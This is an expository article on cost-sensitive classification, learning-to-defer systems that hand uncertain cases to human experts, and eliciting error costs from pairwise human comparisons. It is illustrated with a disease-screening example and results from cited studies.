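# Learning binary decisions and deferral rules from pairwise human preferences

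## The decision to be learned: predict yes, predict no, or defer

Many automated systems answer a yes-or-no question about one case at a time, such as whether a scan shows a possible tumour or whether a bank should accept an application to open an account. Some can also defer the case to a person. Choosing well among the three options depends on how probable a "yes" is, how much harm each kind of mistake does, how often the person errs, and what the person's time costs. The people who run such systems often cannot quantify these things, but they can usually say which of two patients looks more seriously ill or which of two mistakes they would rather accept. Learning from pairwise preferences is the attempt to estimate these quantities, or the decision rule itself, from such comparisons.

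The example throughout is a screening programme for a disease. A case is one patient, described by features x such as age, blood values and an image. The true label y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and nobody knows it when the decision is made. The case probability, η(x), is the probability that y is 1 given x. Answering yes sends the patient for further tests, and answering no sends them home.

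### Two actions and one threshold

A utility is the value a person assigns to taking an action when the true label is y. Two actions and two labels give four utilities, U(yes, 1), U(yes, 0), U(no, 1) and U(no, 0). *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts that Pauker and Kassirer brought this way of reasoning into medicine in 1975. Their model, as *The threshold model revisited* restates it, gives the probability of disease at which treating a patient has the same expected utility as not treating.

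It is easier to work with costs, meaning utility lost relative to the best action for that label. The cost of a false negative, C_FN, is U(yes, 1) − U(no, 1). The cost of a false positive, C_FP, is U(no, 0) − U(yes, 0). In the screening example a missed case costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, so the error table looks like this:

| | Patient is ill (y = 1) | Patient is healthy (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
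| Answer yes | 0 | C_FP = 1 |
| Answer no | C_FN = 4 | 0 |

Take a patient with case probability η. Answering yes is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − η) × C_FP. Answering no is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is η × C_FN. Yes is the cheaper answer when

(1 − η) × C_FP < η × C_FN, that is, when η > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is 0.2 here. A patient with a case probability of 0.3 is more likely healthy than ill, but the system should still flag the patient because predicting yes has an expected cost of 0.7, while predicting no has an expected cost of 1.2. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula and a similar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

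The formula can also be used to infer the ratio C_FN / C_FP from a threshold t, since the ratio equals (1 − t) / t. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a 2008 paper on judging diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more and refuse it otherwise. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% would imply a ratio of 19.

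Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision. Adding 10 to all four utilities leaves the differences that define the costs at 1 and 4. Multiplying all four by 10 raises the costs to 10 and 40, but 10/50 is still 0.2. In general, a shift cancels inside each difference, and a positive factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the fraction. Elkan concludes that a two-by-two cost table has only one degree of freedom that affects decisions. This helps when learning the table from preferences, which have no natural zero or unit.

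People who write costs down by hand still mix baselines. Elkan's example is the table that accompanies a German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. He objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whoever the applicant is, so the 1 is forgone profit and has a different baseline from the 5. Totals from this table misstate what the bank gained or lost, but the table still leads to the right decision on each applicant. This is because recording a profit of 1 for accepting a good customer, instead of a loss of 1 for refusing one, shifts both entries for good customers by the same amount, and the bank's decision doesn't affect who is a good customer. The costs in the screening table are also suitable for making decisions but not for adding up profits and losses.

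### The third action

Now let the system pass a patient to a radiologist. She can be wrong as well, and consulting her takes time and money whatever she answers; that second part is the deferral fee. Write FNR(x) for the chance that she misses the disease in an ill patient with features x, and FPR(x) for the chance that she flags a healthy one. Then

expected cost of deferring = η(x) × FNR(x) × C_FN + (1 − η(x)) × FPR(x) × C_FP + fee.

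*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão et al., 2024) uses much the same expression, averaged over cases and without the fee, to calculate what a fraud analyst's mistakes cost a bank.

The optimal rule is to compute the three expected costs and take the action with the lowest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the radiologist misses 10% of ill patients and flags 5% of healthy ones, and that the fee is 0.1, a tenth of a false alarm. Three patients then come out as follows:

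| Case probability | Cost of yes | Cost of no | Cost of deferring | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.157 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.255 | defer |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.465 | yes |

If the error rates are the same for every patient, the deferred cases are those whose probabilities fall in a middle range. The ends of that range depend on the fee and the error rates.

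Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) restate this rule in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, in a form they credit to Chow (1970). The system defers when the expert lowers the expected loss by at least the fee. For the patient at 0.30, the expected loss is 0.70 with the better automatic answer and 0.155 with the radiologist, before the fee. The reduction is 0.545, well above the fee of 0.1, so the system defers.

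When deferring carries a fee, multiplying both error costs by the same factor leaves decisions unchanged only if the fee is multiplied by that factor too. If the error costs rise tenfold and the fee stays at 0.1, the fee becomes smaller relative to them, so more patients should go to the radiologist. The decisions of a system with three actions therefore depend on two ratios, C_FN / C_FP and fee / C_FP, as well as on the case probability and the expert's error rates.

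Older work on classifiers with a reject option assigned a constant loss to declining to answer, so the classifier declined whenever it was unsure enough. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that somebody still has to decide the rejected cases, and that this person is better at some than at others. They proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to either predict or hand the case to an expert, taking account of that expert's errors. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment but the doctor is worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They also proved that the older approach is the special case in which the expert has the same loss on every example. In the screening example, suppose the radiologist misses half of the ill patients of a particular type and flags 40% of the healthy ones. If a patient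 of that type has a 0.30 probability of being ill, deferring has an expected loss of 0.98, so it is better to flag the patient automatically, with an expected loss of 0.70.

### Training a system that can defer

A deferral system has a classifier h, which answers yes or no, and a rejector r, which decides who handles the case: r(x) = 0 leaves it with the classifier and r(x) = 1 sends it to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote what has become the standard deferral loss:

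L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1[r(x) = 0] + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) × 1[r(x) = 1] ].

Here m is the expert's answer, ℓ is the loss from the classifier's answer, ℓ_exp is the loss from deferring, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the screening programme, ℓ is the error table, and ℓ_exp is the same table applied to the radiologist's answer, plus the fee.

Gradient methods cannot minimise this loss directly, because the indicators jump between 0 and 1. Madras and colleagues smoothed it by letting the system defer with some probability and training that probability together with the classifier, as a mixture of two experts of whom only one can change. Mozannar and Sontag instead reduced the problem to cost-sensitive classification. They treated "defer" as one more class and gave every training case a list of costs, one per action. The screening example has four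 kinds of training case:

| Training case | Yes | No | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, radiologist says yes | 0 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Ill, radiologist says no | 0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Healthy, radiologist says no | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Healthy, radiologist says yes | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The model produces three scores for a patient, one per action, and takes the action with the highest score. During training, a softmax turns the scores g_i into positive shares that sum to one, p_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_k exp(g_k). The surrogate loss, an easily minimised stand-in for the cost that one cares about, is then

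−Σ_i (c_max − c_i) × log p_i,

where c_i is the cost of action i on that training case and c_max is the largest cost in its row. For an ill patient whom the radiologist caught, the weights are 4 on yes, 0 on no and 3.9 on defer, so training raises the scores of yes and defer almost equally. If she missed the disease, the weights are 4.1, 0.1 and 0.

This works because, averaged over all patients with the same features, the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the average weights, and the action with the largest average weight has the lowest expected cost. Minimising the surrogate over all possible score functions therefore yields the optimal decisions, a property called consistency. When every error costs 1 and the fee is zero, the loss simplifies to −log p_y − 1[m = y] × log p_defer. Its minimiser defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's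 best guess.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the simpler loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who labeled some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. On average, it scored about one percentage point higher than a baseline that trains separate models of the classifier's and the expert's confidence. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was nearly eight points. In the same experiments, the mixture approach learned never to defer.

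Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes unlimited data and unrestricted functions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) recount that in 2023 Mozannar and co-authors showed that the 2020 loss can fail to find a perfect classifier and rejector even when the chosen family of models contains them. Mozannar and co-authors proposed another loss without this flaw, but left open whether it was also consistent. Work in 2024 answered that question with a family of losses for one expert that have both properties, and Mao and colleagues then derived losses with both properties for several experts. For a close relative of the cost-weighted loss, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that the regret, meaning the expected cost of the rule minus that of the best rule, is at most 2√(C₀u), where C₀ bounds the cost of any action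 and u is the distance of the surrogate loss from its minimum. The bound can be applied to the screening example, with C₀ = 4.1, by counting "always yes" and "always no" as two free experts. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 then requires u to fall to about 0.0006. The actual regret may be smaller than the bound, though Montreuil and colleagues also cite findings that losses of this type can underfit.

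### Four quantities that may be missing

All of this assumes a training set that gives the true label and the expert's answer for each case, along with a cost for every outcome. Mozannar and Sontag state this assumption. In practice, any of the rule's four inputs may be missing.

A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if about one in five patients to whom the model assigns 0.2 is ill. *To do or not to do* (2021) therefore requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and popular type, tend to rank cases correctly but push their probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Calibration needs true labels, which a screening programme may never get for the people it sends home.

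Error costs are even harder to obtain. Physicians often balance benefits against harms by intuition, according to *How do physicians decide to treat*, a 2014 study of the threshold model, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that thresholds can differ between patients and between clinicians. Banks have the same difficulty. The fraud data that Alves and colleagues used came with a target, to catch as much fraud as possible at a false positive rate of 5%, but no explicit costs. They inferred from the target that a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a false alarm. They then repeated their experiments with ratios five times larger and five times smaller, which suggests how uncertain the inferred figure is. Costs may also vary from case to case, for example with the size of a payment, so Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) proposed estimating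 both costs and probabilities from data.

Estimating the expert's error rates takes many expert answers. Alves and colleagues point out that methods for teams of experts require every expert's answer on every training case, while real records often hold only one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds that querying experts this much during training defeats the purpose of a method meant to reduce how often they are consulted. Mozannar and Sontag tried predicting the missing information. They used human annotations for 5,000 images to train a model to predict where the annotator errs, then applied its predictions to 50,000 more images, reaching 96.3% system accuracy against 95.1% for the baseline. Systems in live use can have even less information. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes systems that observe only the loss of the chosen action. Much of the experimental support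 for deferral also comes from simulated experts. The nine fraud analysts in the work of Alves and colleagues were synthetic, and *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists among its limitations the lack of real human annotations and the use of an expert whose behaviour never changes.

Soen and colleagues and Montreuil and colleagues treat the fee as a known number. For a hospital, the fee would combine salary with the delay to other patients, and someone would have to convert the total into an equivalent number of false alarms. Alves and colleagues doubt that a constant fee suits a workplace with shifts and days off, and instead limit each expert's caseload.

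### Pairwise comparisons

A pairwise comparison is a question that shows a person two things and asks which she prefers or ranks higher. The two things may be patients, outcomes, classifiers or ways of handling one patient, and each kind of question bears on different unknowns. Since people do not answer with perfect consistency, a learner needs a model of the noise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options A and B have utilities u_A and u_B, then

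P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

The head of the screening programme is asked whether she would rather flag a patient with a case probability of 0.3 or send the patient home. Flagging has an expected cost of 0.7 and sending the patient home has an expected cost of 1.2, so the utilities are −0.7 and −1.2, a difference of 0.5. Under the model, the probability that she prefers flagging is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62.

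Adding a constant to both utilities changes neither the preference probability nor the decision threshold. Multiplying every cost by ten, however, would raise the utility difference to 5 and the probability to 0.993, while leaving the threshold at 0.2. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the utilities therefore expresses how consistently the person answers. A learner has to estimate this scale along with the cost ratio, although only the ratio enters the threshold.

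Predicting a person's answers is also easier than recovering her utilities. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies utilities that are weighted sums of features. A learner that doesn't choose its comparisons can efficiently learn to predict further answers, at least when the noise and the data are well behaved. For many data distributions, however, it cannot recover the weights without strong assumptions, even from noise-free answers, whereas a learner that picks its own questions can. The same difficulty would arise in the screening programme. Someone who always ranks a missed case as worse than a false alarm is perfectly predictable on that question, but her answers are compatible with any cost ratio above 1.

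## Choosing what the expert compares

A hospital that asks the wrong kind of comparison can collect thousands of answers and still not know whom to flag. The screening programme could put five kinds of question to its staff:

| Question | What the answers can reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two patients is more likely to be ill? | The order of the case probabilities | The probabilities themselves, the costs and the threshold |
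| Which is worse, one missed case or k false alarms? | Whether C_FN / C_FP is above or below k | Every patient's probability and the radiologist's error rates |
| Which of these two classifiers is better, given their errors? | Whether C_FN / C_FP is above or below the rate at which one classifier trades misses for false alarms against the other | Every patient's probability, and the cost ratio too if one classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds |
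| For this patient, yes or no? | Which side of the threshold the patient is on | Whether the probability or the costs put the patient there |
| For this patient, is the machine's or the radiologist's answer better? | Which answer the judge agrees with or, after a firm diagnosis, which was right | The fee, how often both are wrong and, after a firm diagnosis, the costs |

The answers reflect the expert's beliefs, so a radiologist who misjudges patients will also put them in the wrong order. The limits in the right-hand column apply even to a perfect judge and can be derived briefly from the decision rule.

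### Comparing cases

Suppose a radiologist compares patients with perfect consistency, and let g be any increasing function that maps probabilities to probabilities. Patient A has a higher η than patient B exactly when g(η(A)) is higher than g(η(B)), so η and g(η) predict the same answer to every such comparison. For example, squaring three patients' probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 gives 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.09, which are in the same order. But a threshold of 0.2 flags the third patient under the original probabilities and nobody under the squared ones. More comparisons would not show which set is right, because both give the same order for every pair.

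Doctors decide whether to treat retinopathy of prematurity, a retinal disease in premature babies, partly by whether the blood vessels in the retina look abnormal enough to count as "plus disease". According to *SmartPlus*, which describes a computer method for scoring retinal images, experts classify these images differently mainly because they use different cut-points. Such experts could agree on which of two eyes looks worse and still disagree about whom to treat. An algorithm that learns from case comparisons therefore needs other information to place the threshold, such as a few patients with a firm diagnosis.

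### Comparing errors and classifiers

If the head of the programme says only that a missed case is worse than a false alarm, her cost ratio C_FN / C_FP could be anything above 1, and the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Asking her whether one missed case is worse than k false alarms narrows the range. If the harm of false alarms simply adds up, she says yes exactly when C_FN / C_FP > k. With her ratio of 4, she would say no at k = 10, yes at k = 3 and no at k = 5, which puts the ratio between 3 and 5 and the threshold between 0.167 and 0.25.

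The comparisons can use probabilities instead of counts. If the head considers a certain false alarm as bad as a one-in-four chance of a missed case, the ratio is 4. The same method can set the fee for consulting the radiologist. With a fee of 0.1, where a false alarm counts as 1, she would accept eight consultations to avoid one false alarm, but not twelve.

An expert who compares two classifiers weighs misses against false alarms over many cases at once. Suppose that on the same 1,000 patients, classifier A misses 10 cases and raises 90 false alarms, while classifier B misses 20 and raises 60. A is better when 10 × C_FN > 30 × C_FP, so preferring A implies that C_FN/C_FP is above 3. A classifier with 25 misses and 70 false alarms would lose to B at every ratio, so asking the expert to compare those two would give no information about the ratio.

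*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this kind of question as metric elicitation. It assumes that the person cares only about the table of errors, so comparing two classifiers means comparing their tables. In the simplest version, her score for a table is a weighted sum, m₁₁ × (share of true positives) + m₀₀ × (share of true negatives). The best classifier then flags a patient when η ≥ m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀), which is the familiar threshold with m₁₁ = C_FN and m₀₀ = C_FP. Her answers determine only the ratio of the two weights, which is enough to set the threshold.

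Hiranandani and colleagues also treat metrics that divide one such sum by another, like the F-measure. Under these metrics, the number of false alarms a person would accept to avoid one miss changes with the totals. No single cost ratio describes someone who judges this way, so a ratio fitted to her choice between two cautious classifiers could be wrong for two aggressive ones.

### Comparing actions and answers

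Asking a doctor whether to flag a particular patient reveals her decision rule directly, since she says yes when η > t. But for any increasing function g, η > t exactly when g(η) > g(t), so the argument about increasing functions applies again, this time to the probabilities and the threshold together. Suppose one doctor estimates probabilities accurately and has a threshold of 0.2, while another underestimates them by squaring each one and has a threshold of 0.04. They flag exactly the same patients, though the first doctor's cost ratio is 4 and the second's is 24.

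Suppose two doctors flag the same patients, but one estimates probabilities accurately and the other underestimates them. A hospital that only wants to copy their decisions can ignore this difference. It matters if follow-up tests improve and the harm of a false alarm halves. The accurate doctor should then flag patients whose probability is above 0.111, while the other will flag only those whose true probability is above 0.143. Knowing the probabilities a doctor works from removes the ambiguity about how she weighs a missed case against a false alarm. If she flags at 0.22 but not at 0.18, she treats a missed case as between 3.5 and 4.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. Inverse decision theory, which uses people's decisions to infer how much weight they give each kind of error, relies on knowing these probabilities.

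A judge can choose between the machine's answer and the radiologist's only when they differ. One answer is then yes and the other no, so for a judge who does not know the diagnosis, choosing between them is the same as choosing an action. If a biopsy has already settled the diagnosis, the judge will pick the correct answer however harmful each kind of error is, so the choice gives no information about that harm.

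The verdicts show who makes which errors, but the overall score can mislead. Suppose the radiologist is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the machine in 40, where the 60 are healthy patients whom the machine flagged and the 40 are ill patients whom the radiologist sent home. If a missed illness counts four times as much as a false alarm, the machine's errors add up to a loss of 60 and the radiologist's to 160, so deferring on these patients would be worse even though the radiologist is right more often. The programme therefore has to split the verdicts by diagnosis before adding them up. Patients whom both get wrong never appear in the verdicts, so the verdicts alone cannot be used to calculate either error rate. This does little harm for deferral, because a shared mistake adds the same loss to both sides and cancels when the two are compared.

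### What inconsistency adds

Real people, unlike the judges so far, are not perfectly consistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model the size of a utility difference can be calculated from how inconsistent their answers are. If a share p of answers favours option A over option B, then u_A − u_B = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that for the head of the programme a missed case costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1. She would call a missed case worse than a false alarm 95.3% of the time (a difference of 3), and a false alarm worse than no error 73.1% of the time (a difference of 1). Those two percentages are enough to recover both costs, although neither question asked her for an amount.

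This works only if the noise model is right, and the 73.1% already looks implausible, because hardly anyone would prefer a false alarm to no error one time in four. A less obvious error in the noise model is more dangerous. Suppose the expert finds it harder to compare a miss with a false alarm, so her answers to that question are twice as noisy. She then calls the miss worse only 81.8% of the time, and the difference in cost appears to be 1.5 and the ratio 2.5. The threshold rises to 0.286, and the programme sends home patients whose risk is between 0.2 and 0.286 when it should flag them. These data can't reveal the error, because two costs can always be chosen to fit two percentages exactly.

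Very large differences are hard to measure even with the right model. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 5 produces a contrary answer about 7 times in 1,000, and a difference of 7 about 9 times in 10,000. A hundred answers would all agree about half the time at a difference of 5 and about nine times in ten at a difference of 7. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved more generally that the worst-case error is unbounded unless one assumes a limit on how far apart the items are. They also assume the noise level is known and point out that comparisons cannot reveal a shift common to all items.

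That shift is a problem for case comparisons because the answers don't reveal it. If the radiologist's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the log-odds of illness as the utility, multiplying every patient's odds by 4 doesn't change the probability of any answer. But it raises the patients' probabilities of illness from 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 to 0.17, 0.41 and 0.63, which moves the middle patient above the threshold.

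### Do people compare better than they score?

The usual reason for asking people to compare is a belief that they do it more reliably than they give numbers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, and chance decided whether a worker gave numbers or picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, with a tie counting as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement among workers. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues gives these figures:

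| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
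| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks and more accurate in six. The exception, taglines, may be due to chance. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalysed six of the experiments, reports 305 direct comparisons of taglines and 195 derived from scores. By a rough calculation from those counts, the standard error of the two-point gap is about four points. The sizes of the other gaps are somewhat uncertain too, because the 2014 version gives different figures for several tasks, including an error of 46% for scored distances where the later version gives 20%.

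One score can hold more information than one comparison, so fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated the underlying values from five workers who made comparisons and from five who gave scores, and repeated this 100 times. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where both kinds of answer were about equally noisy, scores were slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons.

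They also proved that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as answers accumulate. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in each and the range of the values, not on the number of items or answers. The theoretical bounds are too far apart to show where the two formats do equally well. With the noise and the limit on the values both set to 1, the upper and lower bounds in the 2014 version differ by a factor of more than 500 million. Shah and colleagues give more useful practical advice, which is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

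*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) helps show that any advantage of comparisons over ratings depends on how people actually answer. In one of its examples, people distort their ratings by reporting a true value r between 0 and 1 as r² on average. The regret of learning from n such ratings can shrink no faster than n^(−1/4), while learning from undistorted comparisons achieves roughly n^(−1/2). If the same distortion affects the comparisons, the advantage disappears. For a choice between two options, ratings then need fewer answers whenever their noise variance is at most 4. This corresponds to a standard deviation of twice the whole 0-to-1 scale, so the condition would hold in any realistic case.

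There is modest recent evidence that experts agree more when they compare items side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested professional translators, who are closer to radiologists than crowd workers are. The same three translators judged each text in three formats. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two. Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22 for marking one translation, 0.25 for marking two and 0.24 for choosing. For English to German, it was 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. Choosing therefore hardly improved on judging one translation at a time. Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about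 a third less, but they found it weaker on subtle differences. Agreement rose most when the translators saw two translations together and still marked every error, which suggests that a clinic might show two scans side by side without giving up the detailed reading.

Another problem with scores is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators chose the lowest or highest score on a five-point scale between 10% and 81% of the time. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared items and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them.

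Time savings vary more. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing abstract art took about 14 seconds and rating it took about 25. For representational art, the times were about 8 and 29 seconds. The study had only five raters. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant saving on a task that takes about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the captions. Comparing two scans also means reading both, so a radiologist may save little time.

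One compromise is to ask the expert how much better one item is than the other. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that, with enough data, ranking items by simple counting works better if one keeps only the direction of each answer and discards its strength. However, their model assumes that the gap between two items affects only the direction of an answer, so once the direction is known, the strength is pure noise. A radiologist who says "much worse" is probably conveying something about the size of the gap, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to average such grades naively.

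In all these experiments, people ordered items by some quality, which is the task of comparing cases. They did not judge which error is worse or which classifier is better, so the experiments don't show whether people can answer those questions more reliably than they can name a cost ratio.

### Picking a question

A programme that has to choose could proceed as follows.

1. Find the unknown that affects the most decisions. If the cost ratio is already between 3 and 5, more questions about costs can only change the outcome for patients between 0.167 and 0.25. If there are few of them, ask about something else.
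2. If there are calibrated probabilities but no costs, ask about errors with amounts attached, and choose each k to split the remaining range. Classifier comparisons do the same job if the programme has labelled cases on which to count errors.
3. If the costs are clear but diagnoses are scarce, ask for case comparisons and keep part of the budget for the diagnoses that will place the threshold.
4. If both are missing and the aim is to reproduce a doctor's current practice, ask her for actions.
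5. If the issue is when to defer, compare the machine's and the radiologist's answers on patients with firm diagnoses, keep ill and healthy patients apart, and ask about the fee separately.
6. Run a small pilot to measure the price and the error rate of an answer before paying for the full round.

A question's error rate usually matters more than its price. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong at random 20% of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information, while one that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. Halving the price of a question is therefore not worthwhile if it doubles the error rate from 20% to 40%, because the programme would need about ten times as many answers.

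The choice of pairs also affects how many questions the expert must answer. Comparing every pair among 100 scans takes 4,950 questions, whereas a standard merge sort needs at most 573. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) applied sorting to medical images with artifacts and obtained a ranking from far fewer comparisons without losing agreement between raters. If the programme must fix the pairs in advance, it should avoid a chain in which each patient is compared only with the next. Shah and colleagues show that, for a given number of answers, the worst-case squared error of a chain grows at least with the cube of the number of items, compared with the square if every item is compared with one common reference. If the reference patient's probability is known to be close to the threshold, each comparison also indicates whether the other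 patient belongs above the threshold.

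## Using comparisons between cases in place of labels

An ordering of patients does not determine the decision threshold, so a learner that relies on comparisons between cases needs more information. Some researchers train a classifier on a fixed set of ordered pairs and assume the overall share of ill patients is known. Others let the learner choose its questions and combine many comparisons with a few labels.

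### Training on ordered pairs

Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, introduced Pcomp classification. The training data are pairs of patients without diagnoses, and the learner knows only that the first patient in each pair is more likely to be ill. To derive a training method, they had to assume how such pairs arise. In their model, someone who knows the diagnoses draws two patients at random. She discards the pair if only the second patient is ill, because the order is then wrong. She keeps all other pairs, including those in which both patients are ill or both are healthy.

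Let π be the share of all patients who are ill, and let f₁ and f₀ be the distributions of features among ill and healthy patients. She keeps a pair with probability Z = 1 − π(1 − π). Among the pairs she keeps, the first and second patients have the distributions

A = [π f₁ + (1 − π)² f₀] / Z and B = [π² f₁ + (1 − π) f₀] / Z.

If 10% of patients are ill, only 11% of the first patients are ill, compared with 1.1% of the second. Being first in a pair is therefore weak evidence of illness. But the two mixtures differ in known proportions, so a subtraction can separate them:

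A − (1 − π) B = π f₁ and B − π A = (1 − π) f₀.

Ordinary training minimises the risk, which is π times the average loss on ill patients plus 1 − π times the average loss on healthy ones. Write ℓ₁ for the loss that the classifier would incur on a patient if she were ill, and ℓ₀ for the loss if she were healthy. Substituting the two equations gives

risk = average over first patients of (ℓ₁ − π ℓ₀) + average over second patients of (ℓ₀ − (1 − π) ℓ₁).

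The right-hand side contains no diagnoses, and its average over a sample of pairs is an unbiased estimate of the risk. Feng and colleagues weigh all errors equally, but the same algebra works for unequal costs if one multiplies ℓ₁ by C_FN and ℓ₀ by C_FP throughout. They also prove a bound on the trained classifier's excess risk that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, so halving the bound takes four times as many pairs.

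A simpler idea is to label all first patients "ill" and all second patients "healthy" and train as usual. With unlimited data, such a classifier flags a patient when A > B, which simplifies to f₁ > f₀, or η > π. It puts the threshold at the share of ill patients, whatever the errors cost. This explains a pattern in the experiments, where the aim was plain accuracy and the right threshold was therefore 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of linear models on USPS, a set of handwritten digits, and CNAE-9, a small set of texts:

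| Dataset | Share of positives | Simple labelling | Unbiased risk | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 0.2 | 75.2% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| USPS | 0.5 | 91.3% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| USPS | 0.8 | 73.1% | 89.9% | 93.7% |
| CNAE-9 | 0.2 | 62.9% | 80.6% | 68.7% |
| CNAE-9 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| CNAE-9 | 0.8 | 62.1% | 84.0% | 78.1% |

Simple labelling does well only when half the cases are positive. The last column shows a second method from the same paper. It starts from the simple labels but trains only on the cases that the current model scores most confidently, and it uses a running average of past models to make the scores more stable. This method was the best in most of the tests with neural networks. A linear model's scores can be too unreliable for the filtering to help, which seems to have happened on CNAE-9.

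The unbiased estimate also worked poorly with neural networks. Because it subtracts some losses, a flexible model can push it below zero, even though the true risk is never negative. The model then overfits. Feng and colleagues replaced negative groups of terms with zero or with their absolute value, which improved accuracy on four image datasets.

### Why the share of positives must be known

The formula for the risk contains π, and the pairs themselves do not reveal it. Suppose two screening programmes each have 1,000 patients, and the only feature is whether a blood marker is high or low:

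| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High marker, ill | 180 | 300 |
| High marker, healthy | 300 | 150 |
| Low marker, ill | 20 | 200 |
| Low marker, healthy | 500 | 350 |

Under the Pcomp assumption, both programmes produce pairs with the same distribution. Both patients have a high marker in 21% of pairs, only the first does in 29%, only the second does in 19%, and neither does in 31%. More pairs would therefore not help to tell the programmes apart, but their best decisions differ. In the first programme, 37.5% of patients with a high marker and 3.8% of those with a low marker are ill, so a threshold of 0.2 flags only patients with a high marker. In the second, the figures are 66.7% and 36.4%, so the same threshold flags everyone.

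Feng and colleagues suggest estimating π from the proportion of pairs that the labeller keeps, which equals 1 − π(1 − π). In the first programme she keeps 84%, so π is either 0.2 or 0.8, and choosing between them requires knowing whether π is above or below one half. The method works only if she discards pairs according to the diagnoses. Feng and colleagues took π as known in their experiments.

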